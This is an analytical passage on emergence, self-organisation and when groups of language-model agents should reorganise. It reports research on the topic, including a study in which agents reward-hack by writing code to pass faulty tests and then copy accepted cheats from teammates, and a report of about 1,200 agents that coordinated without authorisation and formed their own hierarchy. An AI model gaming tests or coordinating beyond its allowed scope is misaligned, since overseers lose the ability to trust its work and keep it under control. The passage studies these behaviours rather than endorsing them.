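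A group can organise itself without emergence if its members already know the result they are aiming for. For example, the ten robots might each carry a map of the ideal division of the town and negotiate until their positions match it. They would have organised themselves, but the pattern would not be novel, because every robot had it in memory from the start. De Wolf and Holvoet also class a group as self-organising but not emergent when one controlling agent holds the plan, even if the group can replace that agent with a more suitable one.

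Their example of emergence without self-organisation is the volume of a gas. This volume results from attraction and repulsion between particles, and no single particle has it. But the gas is in a stationary state, where particles change places while the amount of structure stays the same, so the gas does not become more organised. The example fits awkwardly with their criteria, because they also require an emergent property to arise as the system evolves, and a gas in a steady state had its volume all along. A better example, which they mention briefly, is a system whose interactions make it switch chaotically between many behaviours without settling into an order that serves a function.

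An ant trail is both emergent and self-organised, since no ant represents the path and the colony becomes more orderly without anyone directing it. De Wolf and Holvoet recommend this combination for large, open systems. Simple agents cannot hold a plan for the whole, so coherent behaviour has to emerge from their interactions. Designers also cannot work out an initial structure that would produce the behaviour they want, so the structure has to form by itself.

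Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues disagree with half of this. They hold that the appearance of emergence implies self-organisation, which would rule out the gas example. The dispute seems to be about whether a static property of a whole can be emergent, and it rarely affects groups of agents that change as they run. De Wolf and Holvoet's other point matters more in practice. A group that rearranges itself without orders may still be following a plan that its members hold.

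### Novelty, irreducibility, levels and observers

De Wolf and Holvoet call a pattern novel if the individuals have no explicit representation of it. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues add that describing the pattern generally requires different concepts from describing the parts. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. An observer can see a "glider", a small shape that travels diagonally, although no cell moves and motion is not part of the rules.

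Irreducibility is harder to define. Dessalles, Ferber and Phan (2008), in *Emergence in Agent based Computational Social Science*, quote the philosopher C. D. Broad, who held that the properties of an emergent whole "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other combinations. This standard seems either too strict or too weak for software. Anyone with the agents' code can run it and watch the pattern appear, but then they are no longer studying the parts in isolation. De Wolf and Holvoet call it a serious misunderstanding to claim that the behaviour of the parts does not contain the emergent pattern. They argue that the pattern is implicit in that behaviour when the parts are studied in their context.

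The philosopher Mark Bedau's notion of weak emergence suits software better. A property of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from all the facts about the parts, but only by simulating the system. Dessalles and colleagues point out that this status may be temporary. If someone later finds a formula that predicts the robots' convoys, the convoys remain a property that only the group can have, but they are no longer weakly emergent.

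The levels also have to depend on each other. The parts produce the pattern, and the pattern then constrains the parts, as when ants follow the trail they have laid or a robot in a convoy can go no faster than the one ahead. Dessalles and colleagues describe another way the pattern can affect the parts when the agents can perceive social facts. Such an agent may notice what the group is doing and change its behaviour in response. Unlike an ant, a language model can do this if it reads a log of its teammates' work.

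Finally, for Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, a phenomenon is emergent only if an observer can identify it as such. The ants' shortest path, for example, exists only for someone who watches the density of ants and pheromone. Similarly, an observer who counts only the ten robots' deliveries per hour will never find a convoy. But once an observer has stated which group-level quantity to look at and what the individual agents do, others can check objectively whether the agents' behaviour produces that quantity through their interactions.

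### Functions that no agent's code contains

The IRIT researchers in Toulouse who developed the theory of cooperative agents (AMAS) give engineers a more specific criterion. They call what a system does as a whole an emergent function if the agents do not know the overall purpose and their knowledge does not encode how to achieve it. The simulated robots that came to use each narrow corridor in one direction meet both conditions, since their rules covered only how to deal with oncoming robots.

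Letting the organisation emerge is attractive when no designer can state the solution. A factory manager can recognise a good schedule by counting late orders, but cannot write down the right schedule for every combination of broken machines and absent operators. Under IRIT's approach, the designer specifies the agents, their means of interaction and, if necessary, their environment, and the organisation emerges. Explicit reorganisation always needs a person or program to devise the new structure.

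Emergent patterns also tend to survive the loss of individual parts. De Wolf and Holvoet observe that a flock remains a flock as birds leave and join, and that damage usually degrades such a pattern gradually. They also give the example of a traffic jam, which shows that this robustness can preserve unwanted patterns.

IRIT's criterion describes how a system came to work as it does, so a group can meet both conditions and still do nothing useful. The criterion is also difficult to apply to language models. One can check that a corridor robot's rules do not mention one-way traffic. But a language model's training text presumably covers traffic, committees and assembly lines, so nobody can rule out that the model already contains the means of organising a group.

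### Whether anyone can steer an emergent result

Dignum and colleagues object that emergent behaviour cannot be predicted or guided. Abbas and colleagues likewise see unpredictability and uncertainty as the key problems of designing a system agent by agent, because the result may include undesirable behaviour that hurts performance. They add that each agent is complex to engineer, because it has to organise the system as well as do its own job. The system is also closed to newcomers that coordinate differently, because all the global requirements are inside the agents. For example, if a group's organisation isn't written down, a robot from another manufacturer can't read it in order to join.

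De Wolf and Holvoet concede part of the objection, writing that the actions of the parts are controllable but "the whole is not directly controllable". Indirect control is still possible. A designer can simulate the group many times under one set of local rules, measure the result, change a rule and simulate again. For the robots that leave electronic marks on their routes, the designer would quickly find that a high value of α (how strongly the marks attract robots) makes the group slow to return to a reopened bridge. Bedau's definition even assumes that simulation can reveal an emergent pattern. Calling a pattern emergent means only that it can't be predicted by inspecting the agents, which is a weaker claim than the one Dignum and colleagues make.

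Tuning requires a way to score the results, so it suits problems whose solutions are easy to recognise but hard to state, and not those where people cannot agree on what a good result would be. It also tests only the conditions that someone thought to simulate. A person who edits a specification to let carriers cross the river knows exactly which permission has changed, but after adjusting α, they know only how the odds shifted in the cases they tried.

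### A statistical test with ten guessing agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a test for emergence based on synergy, which is information that several sources provide only jointly. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin, you can't learn anything about whether the results match from one coin alone, but you can tell once you see both.

Let V<sub>t</sub> be the state of the group at time t and X<sub>k,t</sub> the state of agent k. The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. One of Riedl's measures is

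S = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) − Σ<sub>k</sub> I(X<sub>k,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>).

If S is positive, the present state of the whole group predicts its next state better than its members' separate contributions added together. S can miss synergy, because the sum counts the same information once for every agent that carries it. Riedl therefore also measures how much of the information about two agents' joint next move comes only from the pair, and how well three agents together predict the state of the group.

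The agents play a game in which each guesses a whole number from 0 to 50 and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. They don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose ten agents have to reach 87. If all guess 8, the total of 80 is too low, and if all guess 9, the total of 90 is too high. Identical agents can go back and forth like this forever. To reach 87, they have to make different guesses, for example with three guessing 8 and seven guessing 9.

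Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third also told agents to think about what the others might guess. Riedl then shuffled the data in two ways to find out what chance alone would produce. Swapping guesses between agents within a round breaks any link between a pattern and particular agents, and shifting data in time breaks the coordination between them.

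| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Do three agents' guesses predict the group's next error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 37% | No better than chance |
| Rules and persona | 44% | No better than chance |
| Rules, persona and thinking about others | 18% | Better than chance |

The groups with the most synergy were thus not the best coordinated. Groups given only the rules had a statistical structure that went beyond their members, but much of it was probably agents overshooting and overcorrecting together. Telling agents to think about others made the groups' behaviour more stable and the agents more distinct from one another, yet success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that agents share) predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both, which fits the idea that a team needs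 a common aim as well as different contributions.

S was above zero on average under all three prompts. However, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the test at the 5 per cent level, fewer than expected by chance. The pooled evidence across 600 groups is strong according to Riedl's tests, but an engineer could not use S to certify a particular team.

The results also depend on the baseline used to represent chance. In a version of the pair test that sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, Riedl removed straight-line trends over time, and the groups that thought about others were the only ones to fail. When Riedl instead compared the groups with simulated agents that halve the range and never coordinate, those same groups were the only ones to pass. Riedl considers the second comparison stricter, which is reasonable because it uses behaviour specific to the game.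 Still, the baseline needs to be chosen in advance, because changing it can reverse the result.

It is also unclear how much of the coordination emerged, if any. The prompt instructed agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to adjust their own guesses "to complement the group". It did not specify who should go higher, so the particular division of roles was new. But it did give the agents a general idea of how to succeed, which IRIT's criterion would rule out.

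Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups using the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved the game in only 5.5 to 14 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt, while groups using the others solved it in 51 to 75 per cent. Qwen3's agents noticed that the feedback was inconsistent with a fixed set of guesses, tried to work out what the other agents were doing, and never stopped reasoning. Riedl reduced this problem by adding an instruction to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once. All of these findings come from one game, which Riedl chose because it rewards complementary behaviour.

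### Naming conventions without a central authority

In a simpler experiment, the pattern is obvious without any information theory. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) put 24 language-model agents into a naming game. In each step, two random agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The prompt does not mention a population, so nobody asks the agents to reach a general agreement.

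The agents still settled on a single letter. Several letters were about equally popular at first, but eventually every agent used the same one. This happened with all four models that the researchers tested, and within 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Populations of 200 agents also settled on a single letter, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

In games with only the letters Q and M, agents from all four models showed no detectable preference in their first move, but their populations favoured M. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to the agents' reactions to their early encounters. After failing with M and then Q, a Llama 3.1 agent returned to M 85 per cent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This difference appeared by the third encounter, so testing agents with an empty memory would not have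 revealed it. The example meets the criteria for emergence well because the agents have no representation of a shared convention, their interaction produces one, and it then determines which letter succeeds for each of them.

The researchers also tested what share of agents had to always play the other letter to overturn a convention. The share ranged from 2 per cent (about one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used.

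In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the game to much larger populations. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words in every possible state of memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents. Across eleven pairs of words and four models, interaction sometimes strengthened an individual preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created one where there was none. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two, although individual agents had almost the same tendencies across all four.

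Larger populations were more predictable. For one pair of words, GPT-4o populations reached the same outcome in 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs as their size increased. Above a threshold size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, a population that reached consensus always reached the same one, and the researchers could calculate the outcome from a set of equations.

These results weaken the claim that nobody can predict emergent behaviour, at least for large populations in a simple game. They also show that tuning by simulation can mislead. In one case, Llama agents preferred one word individually, but groups of six or more tended towards the other, so a test with four agents would have given the wrong prediction for larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related effect in groups of 20 to 500 agents that hold opinions.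 As the groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the influence of the model's own bias tended to weaken.

### The spread of cheating

Agents can also pick up harmful habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that every correct solution fails. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

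Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The agents had not yet interacted, so this was not emergence in De Wolf and Holvoet's sense, although Vaid describes the cheating as emerging spontaneously. Vaid's follow-up traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests counts as accepted. Among single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record but not the sentence.

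Whether cheating then spread did depend on interaction. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, against 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In other experiments, agents saw the same cheat and only its description in the record changed. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents apparently took the accepted label as permission, while the code itself showed them a way to pass a test that honest work could not pass.

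Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This last comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid randomly assigned only the planted cheating neighbours.

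The effect also has limits. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. The growth and spread of cheating through a network are properties of the group, but cheating itself is not, because a single agent can do it too. Cheating is therefore a weaker case of emergence than the naming game on the criterion of novelty.

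### Shared habits and organisations

An organisation gives agents different things to do and lets some depend on others, often with a rule about whose decision stands. The naming convention and the cheating are not organisations, because in both cases agents come to do the same thing. Two agents can exchange places after a population has settled on the letter M without changing anything, because both say M. But if a sorter and a carrier among the delivery robots exchange places, parcels may stop moving until each has learned the other's job. Riedl's exchange of guesses between agents tests for much the same thing, so the guessing game is a better place to look for roles than the naming game. In Vaid's networks, the experimenter also fixed the links, so the agents could change their behaviour but not the topology.

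Organisations can also outlast their members more easily than habits can, because a role can remain when its holder leaves. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, so most of the habit disappeared with the agent that had it.

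Outside such experiments, language-model agents have developed more than shared habits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had coordinated without authorisation. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), they formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs, and they developed their own management rules. The group therefore had an organisation, with roles and authority. Its hierarchy may well have been emergent, since it arose from the agents' interactions and no designer had planned it. But once an agent was assigning jobs according to its own plan, the changes it ordered were no longer novel relative to the parts, so De Wolf and Holvoet would class them as self-organisation without emergence.

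## When a change in demands or surroundings justifies a new structure

Reorganising takes time and computing power away from the work, and it can break arrangements that other agents rely on. A group therefore needs a way to tell whether a change in its circumstances justifies a new structure.

### Where the pressure comes from

Even if nothing else changes, a group may face a heavier workload or a new goal, and these call for different responses. If the ten delivery robots have to carry twice as many parcels, more carriers may be enough, but if they also have to deliver hot meals within 20 minutes, they may need a new role. *The Use of Organizational Self-Design to Coordinate Multiagent Systems* (Kamboj, 2009) describes two ways an overloaded software agent can create a helper. It can clone itself and hand over half of its waiting tasks, or it can divide a task and hand over one part. Cloning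 does not help if a task is too big for any single agent. If the parts of a divided task depend on each other, the two agents have to coordinate.

Membership can also change when agents join, leave or fail. Picard and colleagues mention a system by Glaser and Morignot that accepts a newcomer only if it increases the utility of the whole system. A failed agent may only need to be replaced. In one of Kamboj's designs, agents regularly check whether others are still running, and each reply includes a record of the sender's tasks and commitments. If an agent stops replying, another agent has it restarted from that record, and the structure doesn't change.

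Other changes, such as a flood that closes a bridge, happen outside the system. The agents may all be working as before, but their division of labour no longer suits the conditions.

Unlike these changes, poor performance is a symptom. It can result from any of them, from a structure that never suited the task, or from something unrelated to the organisation, as in the cases where the environment rules out every useful behaviour. A fall in deliveries is therefore a good reason to investigate, but does not by itself justify reorganising.

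### The success of the organisation and of its agents

According to Picard and colleagues, *Dynamic Reorganization of Agent Societies* (Dignum, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2004) links the decision to reorganise to two kinds of utility. The organisation's utility depends on the success of its interactions, roles and structure. An agent's utility depends on its own goals and on the resources it produces and consumes, so it can differ between agents.

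Among the delivery robots, an interaction succeeds if, for example, one robot hands a parcel to another as planned. A role succeeds if its holder does what the role requires, and the structure succeeds if the roles together get parcels to their addresses. Checking all three helps to locate a fault. If handovers keep failing on an icy corner, the robots can meet somewhere else. If every handover works and every carrier does its job, but parcels still pile up at the freight yard, the structure is probably at fault, because no role covers the yard.

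Low utility for a single agent can justify a new structure even when the group as a whole is doing well. Suppose one carrier serves all the steep streets and wears out its battery twice as fast as the others. If one company owns all ten robots, it may accept this. But if the robots belong to different firms, the carrier's owner may withdraw it, and the group loses a member it could have kept by sharing out the steep streets. Tracking only deliveries would reveal the problem too late to prevent this loss.

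### What designers can foresee

How a group should change depends partly on what its designers know in advance. Picard and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change on this basis.

| What designers know in advance | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When to change, and to what | Predefined | A soccer team agrees to switch formation in the thirtieth minute |
| Which signs call for a change, and what procedure to follow | Controlled | An agent takes on a mediator role when its neighbours cannot solve their part of a shared problem |
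| Only what a single agent can notice and do | Emergent | A part in a self-assembling machine receives negative feedback and adjusts how it interacts with its neighbours |

A predefined change can be scheduled. If the delivery company knows that parcels double every December, it can write the December roles in the summer, and no robot has to diagnose anything. The schedule doesn't help if the rush comes in October. For a controlled change, the company might instead instruct the dispatcher to open a sorting post wherever more than 50 parcels have waited for an hour. The company then doesn't have to predict when or where a rush will happen, but someone still has to know that a backlog is the right warning sign and a sorting post is the right remedy.

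If designers don't know what signs show that the whole group needs a new structure, or what that structure should be, they can still give each agent a local signal to monitor, such as its own idle time or a stimulus above its response threshold. The "emergent" changes in this scheme are self-organisation by local rules, whether or not they produce a new pattern at group level.

A group may know when to reorganise but not which structure to adopt. The robot soccer team that learned to reorganise did so on a fixed timer, but had to find out by trial and error which formation to choose.

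A language-model controller can propose repairs that no designer foresaw. Local adjustment is therefore not the only way to handle an unforeseen problem, provided that the controller can learn enough about the group in time.

Foresight can also grow as a system runs. Picard and colleagues suggest that a system could start with emergence, record the organisation that results and install it as an explicit structure. It could then reorganise that structure as needed, and return to self-organisation when the known organisations no longer work. The delivery robots, following local rules, might discover that three of them should work south of the river, and the company could add this to the file for the next time the northern depot closes.

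### A break-even rule

Knowing how to change does not settle whether to. Let p be the chance that the new structure helps, g the gain per hour if it does, T the number of hours before conditions change again, and C the cost of changing. Reorganising pays off on average if

p · g · T > C.

Suppose a new structure would let a group complete 2 more tasks an hour, but changing to it takes as much work as 30 tasks. If the change is certain to succeed, the group makes up for that work after 30/2 = 15 hours of stable conditions. If the change has a 50% chance of success, the average gain is only 1 task an hour, so the group needs 30 hours of stable conditions.

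This version assumes that an unsuccessful change costs C but does no further harm. If the wrong structure instead loses l tasks an hour and the group keeps it, the condition becomes

[p · g − (1 − p) · l] · T > C.

If a new structure is equally likely to gain two tasks an hour or lose one, the average gain is half a task an hour, so the group needs 60 stable hours. Reorganising can therefore be worthwhile for much shorter stable periods if the group can recognise a bad structure and easily undo it.

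Waiting for better evidence raises p but uses up T. Suppose the group could monitor the situation for ten hours and then learn that the chance of success is either 90 or 10 per cent, each equally likely. It would then reorganise only if the chance were 90 per cent. If conditions will last 40 hours, changing at once gains 0.5 × 2 × 40 − 30 = 10 tasks on average, and waiting gains 0.5 × (0.9 × 2 × 30 − 30) = 12. If they will last 100 hours, changing at once gains 70 and waiting gains 66. Careful diagnosis is thus worth more when the decision is close, and a group that expects a long stable period may do better to act early.

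T is usually the hardest quantity to estimate because it requires a forecast of the next disturbance. Gains and costs are easier to compare. *Reorganization in dynamic agent societies* (Alberola Oltra, 2014) develops a method for comparing them across several dimensions of an organisation. The method searches for the adaptation with the greatest potential improvement in utility, given the cost of reorganising.

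### Environments that change slowly

Kamboj and Decker (2007), in *Organizational self-design in semi-dynamic environments*, argue that many real environments change too much for a structure designed in advance, but that some features of these environments change slowly or not at all. A structure can then stay useful for long enough to justify the effort of creating it. The contract net is at the opposite extreme from a structure designed in advance. Its agents bid for each task afresh, so they gain nothing when new tasks resemble earlier ones.

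Kamboj's dissertation describes how agents in such an environment can decide to change. Each agent calculates the shortest time in which it could finish a task and the time that would guarantee completion. For example, if a task might take 3 to 5 time steps if it goes one way and 5 to 7 if it goes the other, these times are 3 and 7. The agent then estimates how much time it has for the task, given everything else in its queue. If it has fewer than 3 steps, it creates a helper immediately. If it has between 3 and 7, it creates one with some probability, and if it has more than 7, it carries on alone. Kamboj prefers this to waiting for missed deadlines, because a single missed deadline may be bad luck, and by the time there have been several, the group has already failed. An idle agent may merge with another, and becomes more likely to do so the longer it has been idle.

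In the uncertain cases, the probability of keeping the present structure is

e<sup>−ΔE/(kt)</sup>,

where ΔE measures the overload or the idle time, t is the time since the last change and k is a constant. If ΔE/k is 10, agents that last reorganised 5 time steps ago keep their structure with a probability of 14 per cent. After 50 steps, the probability is 82 per cent. The group thus experiments while it is adjusting to new conditions and ignores brief disturbances once it has settled. (Kamboj caps the probability so that an old structure can still change.) One could argue for the opposite rule, since a period of frequent change is also when a new structure has the least time to pay for itself.

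Kamboj tested these agents in 40 simulated runs with randomly generated tasks. In half of the runs, a task arrived every 15 time steps, and in the other half, the interval switched between 15 and 30 steps after every 20 tasks. The self-designing groups completed more tasks than contract-net groups of 8, 10 or 12 agents. They completed about as many as contract-net groups of 14, but with an average of 9.6 agents in the steady runs and 7.4 in the changing ones. They also responded faster than all the contract-net groups.

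These experiments support keeping a structure over building a new one for every task. They provide less evidence for changing an existing structure, because Kamboj did not include a well-chosen fixed organisation in this comparison. Part of the advantage presumably comes from not holding an auction for each task.

### Contingency theory, from firms to agents

Kamboj and Decker's premise that there is "no best way to organize" echoes contingency theory, the view in organisation studies that the best structure depends on an organisation's circumstances. In *The Management of Innovation* (1961), Burns and Stalker studied British firms, many of them in electronics, and described two types of management. A mechanistic firm has precisely defined jobs and sends instructions down a hierarchy, which suits stable conditions. In an organic firm, people keep redefining their jobs and consult colleagues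 at every level, which suits changing conditions.

Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and Environment*, compared ten firms that made plastics, packaged foods or containers. The plastics firms faced the most uncertainty. The successful ones had departments with very different goals and ways of working, and worked hard to coordinate them. In the more stable container industry, the successful firm had more similar departments and could rely on its hierarchy to coordinate them.

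Researchers can test the general idea more directly on agents than on firms, because they can run the same task under many structures. Martin and Barber (2006) did this with decision-making frameworks, which specify the agents that make a group's decisions. They found that, in at least one multi-agent system, no single framework was best in every situation that arose during a run. Adapting the framework to the situation could improve performance over both fixed and random frameworks. Kamboj's contract-net experiments lack a comparison with fixed structures.

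Kamboj did, however, run a much larger set of simulations on how to divide work between an overloaded agent and its new helper, covering 648 combinations of conditions with 20 randomly generated tasks for each. The best division depended on whether the aim was to minimise agents, messages or resource cost. A rule that gave both agents similar amounts of work used the fewest agents, or tied for the fewest, in 620 combinations. Dividing tasks at their highest level led to the fewest messages in 571, and a rule that minimised resources had the lowest resource cost in 573.

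The choice often made no difference to the share of tasks completed, though. In 342 combinations, the three rules and a random division were statistically indistinguishable. Kamboj attributes this to the agents making good decisions about when to create helpers and when to merge, however they had divided the work. If this is right, a group that can adjust its structure easily has less need to start with the right one, at least for completing tasks.

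Ease of adjustment is also the main difference between agents and firms. A firm that reorganises has to retrain people and renegotiate their positions, so it needs a structure that will fit for years. A language-model agent needs only a new prompt. If this reduces the work lost to reorganising in the earlier example from 30 tasks to 1, a change with an even chance of success is justified if it will be useful for just over an hour. A group of agents could then be mechanistic for routine work in the morning and organic for an unfamiliar problem in the afternoon.

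But C includes more than the switch itself. An agent that takes over a role may lack the background its predecessor had built up, and other agents may still expect the old arrangement. A switch that is easy to make is also no more likely to be the right one.

The idea that no structure is best everywhere therefore applies well to agents, but the specific pairings of structure and setting from the 1960s are less certain to apply. Lawrence and Lorsch's departments differed partly because the people in them had different goals and habits, whereas agents that run on the same language model may differ only in their prompts. New experiments are needed to find out whether an organic structure suits such a group in an uncertain setting.

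### Requirements that appear during the task

Agents can also face new demands when nothing in the world has changed, because they discover requirements that nobody stated at the start. *RepoMAS* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks of this kind "progressively specified tasks". In one example, a user asks programmers to let old lock files expire after a configurable time. The user doesn't say that the new option should be measured in seconds and stored separately for each lock, but the existing code shows that it should.

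Song and colleagues built a benchmark of 270 such tasks in coding, mathematics and questions about documents. Of the 1,551 requirements, 46 per cent are latent, meaning that a system has to find them through evidence or analysis specific to the task, and no user adds them along the way. The score is the share of requirements that the final answer meets, with a latent requirement counting three times as much as an explicit one.

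RepoMAS keeps a list of requirements, a graph of subtasks and a graph of agents. When the work reveals a missing requirement or a failure, the system records it as an "issue" with the supporting evidence and drafts a change to any of the three. After a validator checks the draft, the agents redo only the affected subtasks and those that depend on them.

With the small model GPT-4o-mini in every role, RepoMAS scored 44.7, compared with 42.9 for the best other multi-agent system and 38.3 for a single agent. Song and colleagues also tested versions that could revise only some of the three descriptions.

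| What the system could revise | Score |
|---|---|
| Requirements, subtasks and agents | 44.7 |
| Requirements and subtasks | 25.8 |
| Requirements and agents | 25.8 |
| Requirements only | 30.3 |

A team that learned of new requirements but kept its old structure thus did worse than a single agent. This is fairly direct evidence that new demands can call for a new structure. Song and colleagues also conclude that subtasks and agents have to change together, since changing one without the other scored lowest. This conclusion is less certain because, on two conventional benchmarks, partial revision scored about the same as revising only the requirements, although full revision was again clearly best.

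The advantage of RepoMAS depends on the model. With GPT-5.5, which also judged the answers, a single agent scored 92.1, RepoMAS 94.5 and the next best system 94.2. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, RepoMAS beat the single agent by 94.1 to 67.5, but another multi-agent system scored 94.5. A strong enough model seems to find most of the hidden requirements without a team that reorganises, so the best structure depends partly on how capable the agents are.

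The experiments also give a rough idea of the quantities in the break-even rule. On coding tasks, 62.5 per cent of the changes that the validator accepted resolved the issue without breaking anything, while 22.5 per cent broke a requirement that the work had previously met. Of the latent coding requirements that RepoMAS discovered, 24 per cent came to light only in the final check, when little work was left to benefit from a new structure. RepoMAS also used more tokens to achieve its gains than the systems it was compared with.

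### A theory of agents that enter and leave

Garnier (2026), in *Agentic Hives*, offers a theory of when to add or remove agents, based on the economics of growth. It consists of theorems and numerical calculations, and Garnier did not run any actual agents. The agents belong to families, such as perception, reasoning and generation, which share resources such as graphics processors (GPUs) and memory. An orchestrator divides the resources to maximise the value of the whole system's output. The number of agents in family j, N<sub>j</sub>, then changes at the rate

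dN<sub>j</sub>/dt = V<sub>j</sub> · N<sub>j</sub>,

where V<sub>j</sub> is the value that one more agent in the family would add, minus its upkeep. A family grows while another agent is worth more than it costs and shrinks when it is worth less.

Garnier derives several consequences. If the supply of GPUs increases, the families that rely on them most should grow by a larger percentage than the supply, and some others should shrink. If families benefit each other strongly enough, two different populations can both be stable, and the system's history determines which one it has. Under certain conditions, the populations can also rise and fall in cycles with no outside cause. An operator could easily mistake such a cycle for a response to new demands.

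However, the calculations do not support these predictions. In an example with five families, Garnier increases the GPU supply by half and reports that the generation family grows from 6.2 to 9.8 agents while the monitoring family shrinks from 3.6 to 3.2. But each agent uses 1 unit of a budget of 30, so the new total of 31.5 agents exceeds the budget.

There is a deeper problem with the measure of value. Garnier uses logarithmic utility in all the calculations, which reduces the stated formula for V<sub>j</sub> to

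V<sub>j</sub> = w<sub>j</sub>η<sub>j</sub>/N<sub>j</sub> − c<sub>j</sub>.

Here w<sub>j</sub> is the weight on the family's output, η<sub>j</sub> describes how output grows with the family's size, and c<sub>j</sub> is the upkeep per agent. The GPU supply and the other families no longer appear, so each family settles at w<sub>j</sub>η<sub>j</sub>/c<sub>j</sub> agents, and there can be neither a second stable population nor a cycle. For the generation family, this gives 0.25 × 0.7/1 = 0.175 agents instead of the reported 6.2. The general theorems allow other forms of utility and may still be correct, but the reported numbers cannot come from the stated equations.

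The model's rule for entry and exit, which adds an agent if its contribution exceeds its upkeep, is sensible. But the model leaves out the resources needed to create or remove an agent, so an operator could not use it to work out how long a change in resources must last to justify a new structure.

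## Whether agents should know the organisation they belong to

Someone has to know the present structure to judge whether the benefits of a new one outweigh its drawbacks. This can be an operator, a controller or the working agents themselves. Researchers disagree about whether the working agents should be organisation-aware, meaning able to represent and reason about their organisation or part of it.

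Hübner and colleagues want agents to read the specification while they run, rather than have it built into their code, because the organisation may change during an agent's life. A delivery robot with "northern sorter" built into its code would keep sorting in the north after an edit to the specification had removed that post. A robot that reads the specification would learn of the change and could also propose changes.

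Swarm designers want agents that need no model of their organisation. Ants and threshold-following workers divide their labour without representing the group, so they can be simple and have no list of members to update when one fails. For example, a robot that can see a pile of unsorted parcels can detect that sorting is needed without consulting a file.

Part of the disagreement is about the definition of self-organisation. Picard and colleagues define it as a process among agents that are unaware of the organisation "as a whole", which rules out agents that know the whole structure. But the definition allows an agent to know something about its neighbours, and agents in many systems have this partial knowledge.

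### What Ferber's second principle rules out

Ferber and colleagues proposed three principles for designing a system around its organisation:

1. The organisational level describes what agents should do, not how they do it. It sets limits and expectations but contains no code for the agents to run.
2. The organisational level does not describe the agents or their minds, so beliefs, intentions and goals have no place in it.
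3. An organisation divides a system into groups. Members of a group can interact freely and may know its structure, but outsiders cannot see it.

Abbas and colleagues read the second principle as requiring "unawareness of agents", meaning that the organisation should be invisible to its members and that changes to it should affect them only through the environment.

The original does not support this. It states that the organisational level "should not say anything about the way agents would interpret this level", so agents may interpret it in any way or not at all. Similarly, job applicants can look at a company's organisation chart even if the job description does not mention their beliefs.

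Other parts of the paper also count against the reading. The third principle lets members know the structure of their own group. In the paper's model, AGR (agent, group, role), an agent has to request a role, and an agent that wants to join a restricted group first applies to a gatekeeper. A very simple agent could send a fixed request, but it would still be asking for a place in an organisation. Ferber and colleagues also criticise earlier agent platforms because agents could not access, accept or refuse the standards that bound them. Abbas and colleagues themselves list AGR, in their table of examples, among the systems whose agents are aware of their organisation.

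The second principle therefore leaves open how much any agent should know about its organisation. Designers who follow it write specifications that both an ant-like agent and a reasoning agent could satisfy, which is useful for mixed groups.

### An agent's own role

An agent that knows its role can recognise which requests belong to it and pass on the rest. Keeping this knowledge up to date takes little communication, because when a role changes, only one agent needs a message.

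How much a role helps a language model depends on what the role contains. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) compared ways of specialising GPT-4o-mini agents. Professional labels gave almost the same results as no role. Giving a role its own capability, such as a tool for profiling datasets, helped only when the capability constrained how the agent worked.

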